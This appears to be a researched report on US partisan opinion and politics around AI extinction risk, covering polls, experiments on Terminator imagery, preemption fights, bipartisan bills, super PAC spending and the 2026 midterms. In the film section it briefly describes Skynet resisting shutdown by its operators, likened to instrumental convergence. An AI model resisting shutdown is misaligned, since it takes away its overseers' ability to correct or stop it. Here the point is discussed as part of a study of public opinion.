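Politico's May poll separated Trump voters who identify with his "Make America Great Again" (MAGA) movement from those who don't. Among non-MAGA voters, 54% wanted AI to be safe and well regulated even if that meant China developed it faster. MAGA voters were evenly divided, with 42% taking the same position and 42% wanting to develop AI as quickly as possible to beat China, even with fewer safeguards. They were also less likely than non-MAGA voters to fear that AI would destroy more jobs than it creates (42% against 51%), and more likely to say the administration had done enough to keep America in the lead (55% against 43%).

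Trump voters who identify with the MAGA movement are more willing to race than other Trump voters, even though Bannon, a prominent figure in the movement, wants superintelligence banned. Fox's April poll also found a favorable view of AI among 57% of Republicans who identified as MAGA, compared with 53% of Republicans overall, though that difference could be chance. The simplest explanation for the pattern is loyalty to Trump, whose own position is much closer to Sacks's than to Bannon's.

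There is less evidence about religion. Evangelicals stood out as worried in the Reuters/Ipsos poll of May 2023, but Fox found in April 2026 that 52% of Catholic voters had a favorable view of AI, compared with 43% of all voters. The Fox poll came a month before Pope Leo's encyclical, which might have changed some minds. Neither result separates conservative believers from liberal ones.

Sex and age matter at least as much as party on some questions. In Pew's June survey, 50% of men and 36% of women thought it highly important for America to lead in AI. Republicans are more likely than Democrats to be men, which could explain part of the party gap, but not a large part. In AIPI's June sample of likely voters, men made up 53% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats. That 17-point difference, multiplied by the 14-point difference between men and women, would account for only about 2 points of the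 20-point party gap that Pew found.

Age made a bigger difference than party to how people saw American leadership. Among people aged 65 and over, 56% thought it was highly important, compared with 26% of those under 30. On other questions, it is hard to tell whether young people are more or less cautious than older people. They were more likely than people over 60 to tell AP-NORC that AI was moving too fast (70% to 60%), but adults under 45 were more likely than older adults to tell YouGov that the pace was about right. In Fox's May poll, 66% of voters under 30 put the public interest ahead of innovation, compared with 88% of those 65 and over. These figures cover young people of all parties, so they may not describe young conservatives.

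Where Republicans live also seems to matter, at least for preemption. Politico found that 59% of Trump voters preferred that the federal government set AI rules, while 24% preferred the states. They were no keener on state control than Harris voters, who split 51% to 27%. But someone can want federal rules and still object to Washington striking down state ones, particularly if no federal rules have replaced them.

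Toscano and Stone tested this with an experiment. They told each respondent about one position that a Democratic or Republican candidate in the respondent's district might take, and asked whether it would make them more or less likely to vote for that candidate. The positions were making AI companies liable for harm to children, limiting state regulation, and speeding up permits for power plants that supply data centers. Toscano and Stone chose the party and the position at random, so differences in the answers can be attributed to those two factors. But people are poor judges of what would change their vote, and Toscano and Stone advise treating the answers with caution.

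Liability was popular with both parties' voters. Republicans nationally were fairly neutral on limits on state regulation, but their views differed by state. In the 17 states where Trump did best in 2024, Republican voters said they would be less likely to support a Republican candidate who favored the limits. In Democratic states they favored such candidates, perhaps because Democrats wrote most of the state laws at risk there.

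## Whether films make people doubt the danger or fear it

Conservatives who call AI extinction a film plot often also claim that people fear AI because they have seen *The Terminator*. People who give the warnings often claim the reverse, that the public laughs at them because the danger sounds like *The Terminator*. Films could have both effects, even on the same person. Since one effect strengthens belief in the danger and the other weakens it, it matters which is larger.

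A familiar film plot might weaken a warning because people class the warning with alien invasions and haunted houses, as entertainment. It might instead strengthen the warning through the availability heuristic, people's tendency to think a danger is more likely when they can easily picture it. Drezner adds that people don't seem to process fiction and nonfiction in fundamentally different ways. Or films may change few minds and just give people a quick way to describe an opinion they hold for other reasons.

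Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver from rural Minnesota, brought up *The Terminator* when the Associated Press interviewed him for its October 2026 report on AI. "People relate to that", he said in the version the Los Angeles Times carried. He seems to mean that the film makes people fear AI, but he also said he didn't know where AI was going, and his main worry was self-driving trucks taking his job. One man's remark can't show how common this effect is, and it isn't clear that the film convinced Theusch himself of the danger.

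Vicsek and Pinter (2026), in *Envisioning AI futures*, found some signs of both effects among 60 students in Budapest, half of them interviewed before ChatGPT came out and half after. Fifty of the students mentioned science fiction without prompting, including seven of the eight who said it had not influenced them. Most thought the films exaggerated something real. Only six called them entirely unrealistic, and two thought them highly realistic. A few found the films so gloomy that they became more positive about AI, which Vicsek and Pinter call a "boomerang effect".

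The students also tended to put the worst outcomes 100 to 200 years away. A film might therefore help people picture a machine takeover but also lead them to think of it as far off. Vicsek and Pinter suggest that people may dismiss real concerns that resemble film plots, but did not measure how often this happens. Students in Budapest also may not think like American conservatives.

### The reasons doubters give

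In 2023 Rethink Priorities, a research group close to the effective altruism movement, asked 1,101 American adults whether they agreed with that year's *Statement on AI Risk*, and why. It recruited them through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Of these adults, 342 disagreed with the statement. One researcher sorted their written answers into themes, and a second reviewed the sorting. An answer could contain several themes.

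| Theme | Share of those who disagreed |
|---|---|
| Other priorities matter more | 36% |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23.4% |
| AI is not a threat yet | 21.6% |
| People will keep AI under control | 8.8% |
| AI brings benefits | 8.8% |
| AI is not capable of it | 5% |
| The fear is science fiction | 2.9% |
| AI has no physical form | 0.6% |

Only about ten people raised the theme of fiction, and some of them were explaining other people's fear rather than their own doubt. One wrote that those who worry "watch a little too many sci fi movies".

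Many people objected to the statement's comparison of AI with pandemics and nuclear war, which probably raised the top figure. Someone who thinks nuclear war is more urgent may still believe that AI could kill everyone. In the answers about control, people often repeated Obernolte and Andreessen's argument that a machine does only what people program it to do.

The 2.9% could easily understate the influence of films, because the researchers counted only explicit mentions of them. They put one answer that rejected "catastrophic fairy tales" in the human control category. The case of the Budapest students also suggests that a film can lead someone to say "not yet". If films also led to every flat denial and every "not yet", the share could be as high as 48%. Rethink Priorities itself warns that people may not know why they hold a view and may make up a reason afterward.

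The study compared answers by age but not by party, and a party comparison based on ten people would have meant little. Among those who disagreed, younger people were more likely to say that other problems mattered more (43.3% versus 27.8%), while older people were more likely to deny that AI would cause extinction (28.4% versus 19.1%). Half of the people who disagreed were 30 or younger, and many of them named climate change as the more urgent problem. Republicans tend to be older and less worried about the climate, so their reasons may well differ.

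### Experiments with killer robots and Skynet

The claim that films cause fear has supporters outside politics. ICDS (2018), an Estonian defense think tank, quotes Paul Scharre, who wrote a book on autonomous weapons. He wonders whether anyone would fear such weapons if science fiction had not "primed us with visions of killer robots".

Charli Carpenter, a political scientist at the University of Massachusetts, tested part of this idea. Campaigners for a ban on autonomous weapons call the weapons "killer robots", and opponents accuse the campaigners of frightening people with a phrase from the movies. In a survey Carpenter describes on the blog Duck of Minerva, people were no more likely to support the campaign when she used that phrase than when she called it a campaign to ban fully autonomous weapons.

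She and her colleague Kevin Young then ran a larger experiment, which they summarize in Good Authority. They asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans which science fiction films and shows they had seen. Half answered before giving their views on autonomous weapons, so that they would have robots in mind, and half answered afterward. Neither the question order nor the "killer robots" label had a significant effect on views in the sample as a whole. With about 500 people in each half, though, the experiment could have missed an effect of up to about 6 percentage points.

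People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to autonomous weapons, but this could just mean that people who dislike such weapons enjoy films about them. Among the most devoted fans only, opposition was stronger when the questions about films came first. This is better evidence that reminding people of films can change their opinions, because Young and Carpenter chose the order of the questions at random. When people explained their opposition in their own words, few mentioned science fiction.

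*Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment closer to the question of extinction by a superintelligence that nobody controls, which is a different danger from a weapon under an army's control. The experiment used a national sample of 1,936 adults in March 2020. Some people read that AI could improve lives and solve many of the world's problems. Others read that it "could spell the end of humanity", and the rest read both statements or neither. Each person also saw either no pictures or one of three sets: the Skynet logo with a Terminator and the villain Ultron from the *Avengers* films; friendly real robots; or voice assistants such as Alexa. Everyone then rated their support for AI, which the researchers scored from 0 to 4.

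People who saw Skynet next to the warning were the least supportive of AI of all 16 groups, averaging 2.22, compared with 2.41 for everyone who read only the warning. If the film had made the warning sound childish, they should have been less affected by it. The most supportive group, averaging 2.70, had read the hopeful statement and seen the voice assistants. Chance alone would usually put about 0.3 points between the highest and lowest of 16 groups this size, so some of the 0.48-point difference may be due to chance.

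With the text ignored, the pictures explained only about 0.2% of the variation in support for AI, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. They seem to have mattered only in combination with the text. This is modest evidence that a film reinforces a warning rather than undermines it. But the experiment measured support for AI, not belief that it could cause extinction, and people can oppose AI for many reasons. Participants also saw only a few still pictures, once, and answered immediately.

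A whole film might do more. PoliSciData's *Dystopian Fiction Fans Might Actually Welcome Violence* summarizes three experiments in which popular dystopian stories increased support for radical and violent political action. Such support is very different from belief about AI, but the results suggest that stories can change political attitudes.

### Viewers over time

The same research team followed many of these people for six months. In March 2020, 11% of 1,936 people mentioned science fiction when asked for the first thing that came to mind about AI (Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues, 2022, *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*). Only 35 named *The Terminator* or Skynet, and a few others thought of friendly machines such as Data from *Star Trek*.

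People who mentioned fiction supported AI about as much as everyone else. Those who mentioned a danger, such as a takeover, lost jobs or surveillance, scored 0.26 points lower. The team interviewed 1,205 of the participants again that fall, and the amount of science fiction they watched did not predict whether their support had risen or fallen.

That average combines two opposite patterns. Support rose with science fiction viewing among people who followed technology news, but fell among people who often talked about technology with friends, family or coworkers. So a film's effect may depend on what else people hear about technology.

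Simple comparisons between viewers and non-viewers can mislead. The University of Delaware reported that 67% of frequent science fiction viewers wanted more AI development, compared with 55% of people who didn't watch it. When Brewer and colleagues accounted for age, sex, education and other traits, viewing was no longer significantly linked to support for AI development. The likely explanation is that the sort of person who watches science fiction also tends to like technology.

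### Whether to mention the film

People who try to persuade the public that AI could cause extinction disagree about whether to mention *The Terminator*, and most of the well-known ones have avoided it. The journalist Kelsey Piper said on a podcast in 2021 that science fiction had damaged work on AI risk, because people who imagine armed robots that hate humanity will find the idea ridiculous. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Soares, complained in 2018 about journalists who illustrate every article with a Terminator.

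Skluug, a pseudonymous writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes both of them and argues that they are wrong about the film. In the first film Skynet decides that all people are a threat, and in the second it fights back when its operators try to shut it down. It doesn't hate anyone, and its behavior is close to what researchers mean by instrumental convergence. Skluug concedes that time travel is absurd and that people would not get such an even fight against a real superintelligence, which would make the danger "worse than Terminator".

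Skluug argues that telling people the danger is nothing like the film backfires, because a speaker who then describes machines wiping out humanity will seem confused or evasive. Skluug also thinks it is dishonest to reject a mostly accurate comparison just because it is embarrassing.

The essay's best example of a film helping a cause comes from the philosopher Toby Ord. He recalls that *Deep Impact* and *Armageddon* came out around the time efforts to track dangerous asteroids won political support, which stayed bipartisan. But people had also watched news coverage of a real comet hitting Jupiter, so it is hard to know how much the films contributed. Ord was not optimistic that campaigns on other risks could repeat this success.

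The evidence slightly favors skluug's view. Few of the doubters in the Rethink Priorities study mentioned fiction, and one reader replied that this should matter to communicators because many of them fear "being seen as sci-fi". Bingaman and colleagues found that a reference to Skynet did not weaken a warning. But nobody in either study heard an advocate compare the danger to a film in front of a skeptical audience. A listener who already suspects that the warning is fantasy might take the comparison as an admission that it is.

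### Whether conservatives are more likely to call it fiction

Trump, Obernolte and Lowry have all described the danger in terms of films or marching robots, but that doesn't show that conservative voters doubt it for the same reason. No survey appears to have asked people whether they think the danger is fictional and published the answers by party.

Poll questions, such as the one about the end of the human race in YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect*, measure people's worry but not their reasons for doubting the danger. The University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) found that 84.2% of Republicans and 85.2% of Democrats consider AI at least somewhat risky for society, but those figures don't show how many of them think a machine takeover happens only in films.

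The timing of the party gap is a reason to doubt that films explain it. In the 2020 survey, Republicans supported AI less than Democrats did, even after Brewer and colleagues controlled for ideology and religion, and their support fell further over the next six months. Democrats and Republicans seem to have since switched places on who is more worried, but *The Terminator* came out in 1984. An old film that people in both parties know could explain the switch only if something else, such as mockery from a party's leaders, changed what the film meant to their supporters.

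Someone can also joke about the film and still believe in the danger. In 2019 the conservative writer at Hot Air who reported Rasmussen's poll joked that the worried majority must include a few people who had never seen *The Terminator*, but he had been telling people for years to wake up to the threat.

A pollster could find out whether conservatives are more likely to call the danger fictional by first asking everyone how likely AI is to wipe out humanity. Those who think it unlikely would then be asked for their main reason. The choices, in random order, could be that the danger sounds like a film, that people will keep AI under control, that the danger is too far off, that companies are exaggerating, or some other reason.

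Finding out whether films cause the doubt would take an experiment. The pollster would show everyone the same warning, add a comparison with *The Terminator* for a random half of each party, and see whether it raised or lowered belief in the warning among Republicans and among Democrats. With *n* people in each of the four groups, the 95% margin of error on the difference between the two parties' reactions is about 196/√*n* percentage points. With 250 people in each group, the margin would be 12 points, too wide to be much use. Reducing it to 5 points would take about 6,100 Republicans and Democrats in total, roughly as many people as Toscano and Stone surveyed.

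## How lawmakers and candidates have divided

Trump and leading Democrats took opposite sides on the warnings of September 2026, but politicians risk little by giving a speech. Votes, bills and campaign money are better evidence of whether AI divides the parties, and they have followed party lines much less closely than speeches have. One reason is that the biggest fight so far has been over whether states may write their own AI rules, and Republicans disagree with each other about that.

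### The ten-year moratorium

In May 2025 House Republicans were moving a budget bill for Trump that would have barred state and local governments for ten years from enforcing "any law or regulation regulating artificial intelligence models" or AI systems. Supporters of the provision wanted to spare companies from fifty sets of rules. The AI critic Gary Marcus objected in *When it Comes to AI Policy, Congress Shouldn't Cut States off*, an essay he wrote with lawmakers from many states, that Congress itself had done almost nothing about AI. The provision would have blocked 20 states' laws on deepfakes in election campaigns, along with any state law that made AI companies pay for catastrophic damage.

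The bill passed the House before most of the clause's opponents had noticed the clause. Angela Paxton, a Texas state senator, was alarmed because her legislature had just passed a law protecting children from AI and would not meet again for nearly two years. Sarah Huckabee Sanders, the governor of Arkansas and once Trump's press secretary, wrote to the leaders of Congress with 16 other Republican governors. Woolf reports that they endorsed Trump's vision of "American AI dominance" but said they could not support a provision that "takes away states' powers to protect our citizens".

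Republicans held 53 Senate seats, so four defectors were enough to remove the moratorium if every Democrat opposed it. Josh Hawley, Rand Paul of Kentucky and Ron Johnson of Wisconsin opposed it. Ted Cruz, who strongly backed the moratorium, tried to win over Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee by cutting it to five years and adding exemptions. When that deal collapsed, Blackburn and Maria Cantwell, a Democrat from Washington State, proposed an amendment to remove the moratorium. The Senate passed the amendment by 99 to 1 on 1 July 2025.

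That count greatly exaggerates how much the senators agreed. A few hours earlier, the moratorium had enough Republican support that Cruz was bargaining over the last votes. A lobbyist for AI safeguards told Woolf that at around one in the morning "everyone sort of realised that the votes weren't there", and most of the moratorium's supporters then voted against it. The vote does show that a small group of Republicans was willing to defy the party's leaders on AI and could beat them when Democrats were united.

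The vote against the moratorium shows much less about senators' views on extinction. Paxton, the governors and Marjorie Taylor Greene objected to the moratorium to protect children and states' rights. Senators who thought the danger to humanity was a fantasy could have voted against it for the same reasons.

### Preemption without Congress

By November 2025, Republican leaders were again seeking support in Congress for preempting state AI laws, according to *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025). On 11 December, Trump acted without Congress by signing Executive Order 14365. The order created a Justice Department task force whose only job is to fight state AI laws in court. States whose laws the administration considers "onerous" can no longer draw on part of a federal fund for broadband internet.

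A president can't repeal a state law. Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center, has made this objection to each of the administration's moves, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). But lawsuits and the threat of losing money can change what states do. Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024. Elon Musk's xAI and the Justice Department both sued over it, and in May 2026 Governor Jared Polis, a Democrat, signed a weaker replacement before any court had ruled. Butler's group says the new version drops many important safety and testing requirements. Colorado might have softened its law anyway, so it is hard to know how much the lawsuits contributed.

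Another Democratic governor, Ned Lamont of Connecticut, instead signed a broad AI law after the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group for technology companies, had asked him to veto it (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026).

### A Republican bill in Utah

California and New York have laws on catastrophic risks from the most powerful models. Democrats control the legislatures in both states and in Illinois, so they can pass bills there without Republican votes. Utah is a better test of what Republicans do, because they control its legislature.

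Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative in Utah who used to work in technology sales at Google, introduced an AI Transparency Act in 2026. It covered developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, a threshold that only very large models reach. Those with at least $500 million in annual revenue would have had to publish a safety plan and report safety incidents to the state within 15 days. Employees who exposed problems would have gained a right to sue. Companies with popular chatbots that children might use would also have needed a child protection plan.

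The bill cleared a House committee without a dissenting vote. On 12 February the White House wrote to the Republican leader of the Utah Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable", and the bill died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

Four months later Fiefia challenged a sitting Republican state senator, Dan McCay, in a primary and won with 69.5% of the vote. Republican primary voters in Utah either liked his stand on AI or didn't hold it against him, though primaries depend on many other things. He plans to reintroduce the bill in 2027.

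At a debate in Washington in December, Fiefia said that states should keep control of children's online safety, deepfakes and fraud, but that the federal government should deal with catastrophic risks that cross state lines (Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). He thinks states have had to step in because Congress hasn't acted. A conservative can therefore oppose preemption in general and still agree that the federal government should deal with the risk of extinction, if it is a real danger.

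### Local officials before the fight

The parties had been moving closer together on regulation before this. In *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) surveyed 524 elected county, town and city officials in spring 2022, before ChatGPT was released, and 504 in spring 2023.

| Agree that government should regulate AI | 2022 | 2023 | Change (points) |
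|---|---|---|---|
| Republican officials | 43% | 68% | +25 |
| Democratic officials | 75% | 84% | +9 |
| Party gap (points) | 32 | 16 | −16 |

If each survey included about 200 officials from each party, the margin of error is roughly 9 points for the Republican change and roughly 12 for the narrowing of the gap. Both changes are probably real. Republican officials became more supportive of regulation while a Democrat was president, when one might have expected them to distrust new federal powers the most.

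In 2023, officials in both parties expected similar effects from AI and differed more over policy. Most predicted more surveillance (83%), misinformation (69%) and political polarization (59%), which are all far less severe than extinction. But 52% said they would feel inadequately informed if they had to make a decision about AI, so these answers are weak evidence of what the same officials think now.

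### Bills with sponsors from both parties

Most of the main proposals on advanced AI in Congress have had lead sponsors from each party. One of the earliest was the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025. It would require developers to put their most advanced systems through a Department of Energy testing program before releasing them, partly to look for signs that people could lose control of them. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) describes most of the others.

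| Proposal | Republican leads | Democratic leads | Main provision |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Risk Evaluation Act | Hawley | Blumenthal | Federal testing before release |
| FRONTIER Act | Obernolte | Lori Trahan | Audits, and a power to suspend development |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Moran | Lieu | Developers must be able to shut systems down |
| Stop Rogue AI Act | Mike Lawler | Josh Gottheimer | Federal guidelines for finding and controlling AI agents |
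| Testing bill, still under negotiation in September 2026 | Thune, Cruz | Klobuchar | Government may block unsafe models |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | None | Casar, with the independent Sanders | Permanent ban, and a pause on advanced AI |

Every proposal except the ban has a Republican leading it. A single sponsor doesn't show what the other Republicans in Congress think. None of these proposals had become law by the start of December 2026. John Thune's support matters more than most because he was the Senate majority leader and could decide which bills came to a vote.

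Jay Obernolte spent years telling people that the real risks of AI were not evil robots with red laser eyes. In July 2026 he introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". Companies that refused to comply could face criminal penalties. The bill was surprising given his earlier remarks. The evidence may have changed his mind, or he may have decided that the power was worth having for dangers short of extinction.

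The bill would also have given Republicans who wanted preemption a ban on new state requirements that AI developers disclose risks, undergo outside audits or report incidents. The ban would have covered most of Fiefia's bill. An earlier draft from Obernolte and Trahan would have preempted state laws for three years, and a safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Fiefia, who later said "Three years is a lifetime in AI", was one of 203 state lawmakers from 42 states who signed a letter in June against a three-year freeze in a House draft.

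A compromise of this kind lets each party claim a win, but it is fragile. A Democrat who fears extinction might accept weaker state laws in exchange for a federal power to stop a dangerous project. If the preemption is removed, a Republican who joined mainly to get a single set of national rules has little reason to stay.

### Two networks and both parties

AI industry money also went to both sides. Two rival networks of super PACs spent heavily on the 2026 midterms, each with one arm for Democrats and another for Republicans.

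Leading the Future launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million from Silicon Valley executives and investors, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #62*. Its largest backers are Marc Andreessen, his business partner Ben Horowitz, and Greg and Anna Brockman. It wants light federal regulation that overrides state laws. Public First, which gets much of its money from Anthropic, wants binding safety rules. Its leaders are two former congressmen, Democrat Brad Carson and Republican Chris Stewart.

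Press reports give very different totals for their spending, mainly because the reports count different things. A Bloomberg story carried by NDTV Profit gives figures for each network. Two broader counts come from Molly White, who writes about technology money in politics. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) uses her tracker's total for AI alone, while *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) adds the cryptocurrency industry.

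| Amount | What it counts | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| More than $63 million | Public First, by its own account | NDTV Profit |
| At least $54 million | Leading the Future | NDTV Profit |
| $72.3 million | Spending on federal candidates that AI super PACs of every kind had reported to the election commission by 6 November | Gage |
| $79 million | AI super PACs' spending on 68 House and Senate seats | Stan |
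| $250 million | AI and cryptocurrency super PACs together | White |

The two figures in NDTV Profit add up to $117 million, well above Gage's total for the whole field. Some of the difference is probably money that federal reports of this type leave out, such as the $2 million or more that Leading the Future spent on the race for governor of Florida. Quoting the $250 million as the AI industry's spending overstates it roughly threefold, because crypto companies spent most of that money, mostly on fights over other laws.

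The networks' largest fight was over Alex Bores, who lost a Democratic primary in Manhattan in June. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. The victory brought protests from OpenAI's employees, and Greg Brockman dropped plans to give Leading the Future another $25 million. In October Ron Conway, the only Democratic donor that Leading the Future had named, said through a spokesman that he would not give again. By the end of that month the AI super PACs were changing tactics because of a backlash in both parties (Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*).

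### What the money bought

Of the 48 congressional candidates that Leading the Future backed, 41 won, compared with 10 of Public First's 17. These figures mostly reflect which candidates the networks chose, so they are weak evidence that the industry's side did better. A super PAC can raise its success rate by giving small sums to candidates who are certain to win, which also earns their goodwill. The crypto network Fairshake did this on a large scale. White (2026) calculates in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were favorites but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones.

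Leading the Future got involved in three competitive general elections, and its preferred candidate lost each one. The most expensive was the Senate race in South Carolina, which Trump had won by 18 points. An allied super PAC backed the Republican, Darline Graham, with up to $4.8 million. The Democrat, Annie Andrews, nicknamed her "Data Center Darline" and went on to beat her.

Republicans backed by Public First, the safety side's network, also did badly. According to Gage, most of them lost, while Democrats it backed won in Colorado, Ohio, Pennsylvania and California. Candidates' party seems to have mattered far more than which network backed them.

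Florida's 25th congressional district is the clearest example because the usual pairing was reversed there. Leading the Future had spent more than $300,000 in the primaries on the Democrat, Jared Moskowitz, while Public First had backed the Republican, Scott Singer. Moskowitz won. If voters had wanted to punish candidates the industry backed, whatever their party, Singer should have had an advantage. Perhaps he did but it was too small, or perhaps few voters knew who had paid for the advertisements.

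Two groups set out to punish politicians friendly to the AI industry, and everyone they targeted lost. Their lists had 11 names in total but covered ten people, nine of them Republicans, because Senator Jon Husted of Ohio was on both. Gage warns that Democrats gained more than 40 House seats that night, which makes the effect of the groups' spending hard to separate from the national swing to Democrats.

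Some winning candidates also disagreed with their sponsors. Byron Donalds, the Republican governor-elect of Florida, had help from Leading the Future but came out in favor of state AI rules. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of the network's main beneficiaries, wants federal guardrails and said that AI could cure cancer but "could also destroy our kids".

The donors' own giving was more partisan than their networks. Andreessen and Horowitz contributed $116 million over the election cycle, mainly to Republicans, according to Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler in *Dems made Big Tech a foil*. Miller and Morris report that Republican campaign groups received more than $600 million in total from technology donors. Judged by donations, Republicans were the party of the AI companies, even though many Republican candidates wanted rules for AI.

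### Mike Rogers in Michigan

Mike Rogers, the Senate nominee in Michigan, was the clearest case of a Republican breaking with Trump on the danger itself. He said Amodei's essay had convinced him that AI development must slow down. He also backed a one-year moratorium on AI data centers in the state.

His opponent, Abdul El-Sayed, went further. He wanted to pause advanced AI until a new agency was in place, halt data center construction, and ban recursive self-improvement. Rogers also faced criticism for holding at least $1.7 million in companies that stood to profit from AI, according to Common Dreams' *El-Sayed Releases Policy Proposal to Get AI Development 'Under Control'*.

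El-Sayed, the Democrat, won, but the result can't show whether fear of AI helps or hurts a candidate, because voters chose between a Republican who wanted to slow AI down and a Democrat who wanted to pause it. The campaign does show that a Republican could win the nomination in a closely fought state, contradict the president on this subject seven weeks before the election, and keep his party's support.

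He also kept the support of one AI group, Alliance for a Better Future, which spent just over $1 million on his behalf. Miller and Morris describe it as a conservative group that favors AI regulation, while Gage lists it as an ally of the technology right. White reports that in Kansas it ran an advertisement that promoted AI but warned that Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez would regulate it "for their benefit". All three descriptions can be accurate if the group wants conservative rules on AI and fears progressive ones.

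### What the exit polls measured

Democrats won both houses and will have at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and 56 Senate seats to 44. AI's critics quickly claimed some of the credit, and the exit polls seemed to support that claim.

In NBC's exit poll, 23% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial factor in their vote, and another 33% called them a major one. Corruption and the cost of living ranked higher. Voters who answered "crucial" favored Democrats by 66% to 31%. MeriTalk's *Democrats Eye Stronger AI Oversight in 120th Congress* reports that 65% of Democrats and 39% of Republicans called the issue crucial or major.

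That 26-point gap is larger than any party gap on AI policy in the polls taken earlier in the year. Much of the apparent rise in AI's importance to voters since June, when only 6% told The Argument that it was one of their top two issues, comes from how the questions were asked. The Argument let voters name only two issues, while NBC let them call any number of factors crucial and asked about data centers as well as AI.

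The lopsided vote among the "crucial" group does not prove that AI won votes for Democrats, because Democrats were already more likely to say that the issue mattered. Suppose that of every 100 voters, 52 would have chosen Democrats, 45 Republicans and 3 somebody else, even if nobody had heard of AI. Now suppose that 29% of the Democratic voters, 16% of the Republican voters and 23% of the others call AI crucial. That gives about 15 Democratic voters, 7 Republican voters and 1 other. They make up 23% of the electorate and split about 66% to 31%, just as in the exit poll, although AI has not changed a single vote. These numbers are invented, and AI may well have moved some people, but the poll would look the same either way.

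Even if AI did move votes, the question can't distinguish voters who fear extinction from those who object to the noise of a data center. Voters went against data centers in 40 of 41 local ballot measures across ten states, with Harwood, North Dakota, the only exception. Those results are good evidence of how voters felt about data centers in particular, because they were voting on the measures separately from Trump or any other candidate.

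Opposition to data centers also has little to do with party. In CBS's exit poll, large majorities opposed having a data center in their community, and in the states where CBS broke down the results, this was true in cities, suburbs and rural areas. Most Republicans were opposed, but most of them still voted for Republican candidates, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026). Earlier CBS polling traced the opposition to worries about the environment and local resources, though more people thought data centers would help local tax revenue than hurt it.

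CBS found that voters who thought AI would do more harm than good opposed local data centers, while those who thought it would help society were more open to them. In the NBC poll, two-thirds said AI would harm society more than help it. But "harm" can include lost jobs, chatbots that endanger children and fake videos, so that figure doesn't measure concern about extinction specifically either.

Trump is another possible explanation for the Democrats' gains. Democrats won the governorship and a Senate seat in Texas and the Senate seat in South Carolina, and flipped six governorships nationwide. A swing that broad would be surprising if AI were the main cause, and voters had other complaints, including high prices and the war with Iran. Some people who disliked the president probably came to dislike the AI companies because their owners had courted him.

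A few winners talked about extinction. Jon Ossoff, who kept his Senate seat in Georgia, said in his victory speech that "tech titans build bunkers" while they warn that their own creation risks human extinction. But he was mostly criticizing the titans, so a voter could cheer the line without believing the warning.

None of the exit polls described here can isolate the effect of extinction fears on voting. To do that, a poll would need to ask about extinction separately from data centers and jobs, then compare people who voted the same way in 2024. For example, it could compare past Trump voters who feared extinction with those who didn't, to see whether the first group was more likely to switch to a Democrat.

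### Since the election

Some Republicans attributed part of the defeat to the party's message about AI. Greta Joynes, a Republican lobbyist for technology companies, told Politico that "'beat China' did not resonate at all in places that it really needed to". Janet Kelly, who leads Alliance for a Better Future, said voters expected very quick action. Laura Loomer, a far-right activist close to Trump, instead predicted that the technology companies would go back to supporting the left, and reminded her followers that Meta had once banned Trump.

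Trump has not changed his position. He wrote after the election that he was "100% in favor of Super Intelligence" and that only foolish leaders would reject the wealth that data centers bring.

In November, House Republicans and Democrats set up an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which has more than two dozen members. Nathaniel Moran, the Texas Republican behind the kill-switch bill, chairs it with two Democrats. The caucus plans to investigate when AI systems malfunction or are hacked, and to advise Congress on how to respond. Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican whom Public First supported, released the outline of a separate AI proposal with two Democrats, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

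The two parties' House leaders, Mike Johnson and Hakeem Jeffries, have also both said they support limiting chip exports to China through the annual defense bill. Brian Mast, the Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, published records showing that the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 advanced chips for Chinese buyers by May, although none had shipped by then. Export limits appeal both to conservatives who want to win the AI race and to people who want fewer very powerful systems, so support for them is weak evidence of what someone thinks about extinction.

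The FRONTIER Act may soon lose its Republican backer, Obernolte. Trahan is rewriting the bill to set a federal minimum while leaving stronger state laws in place, and she wants companies to disclose and audit any use of AI to build its successors. Obernolte has not agreed to the changes, and she may go ahead without him. If she does, the most developed House bill on catastrophic risk will become a Democratic one. The parties would then have split over states' rights to regulate AI, with no sign that they had come to disagree about the danger.

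Democrats are also divided. Some of the incoming committee chairs are lobbying against the proposed select committee on AI. On 1 December, Democratic senators kept Chuck Schumer as their leader instead of Chris Van Hollen, who had backed a joint House-Senate committee. Sanders intends to revive his ban on superintelligence in January, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*.

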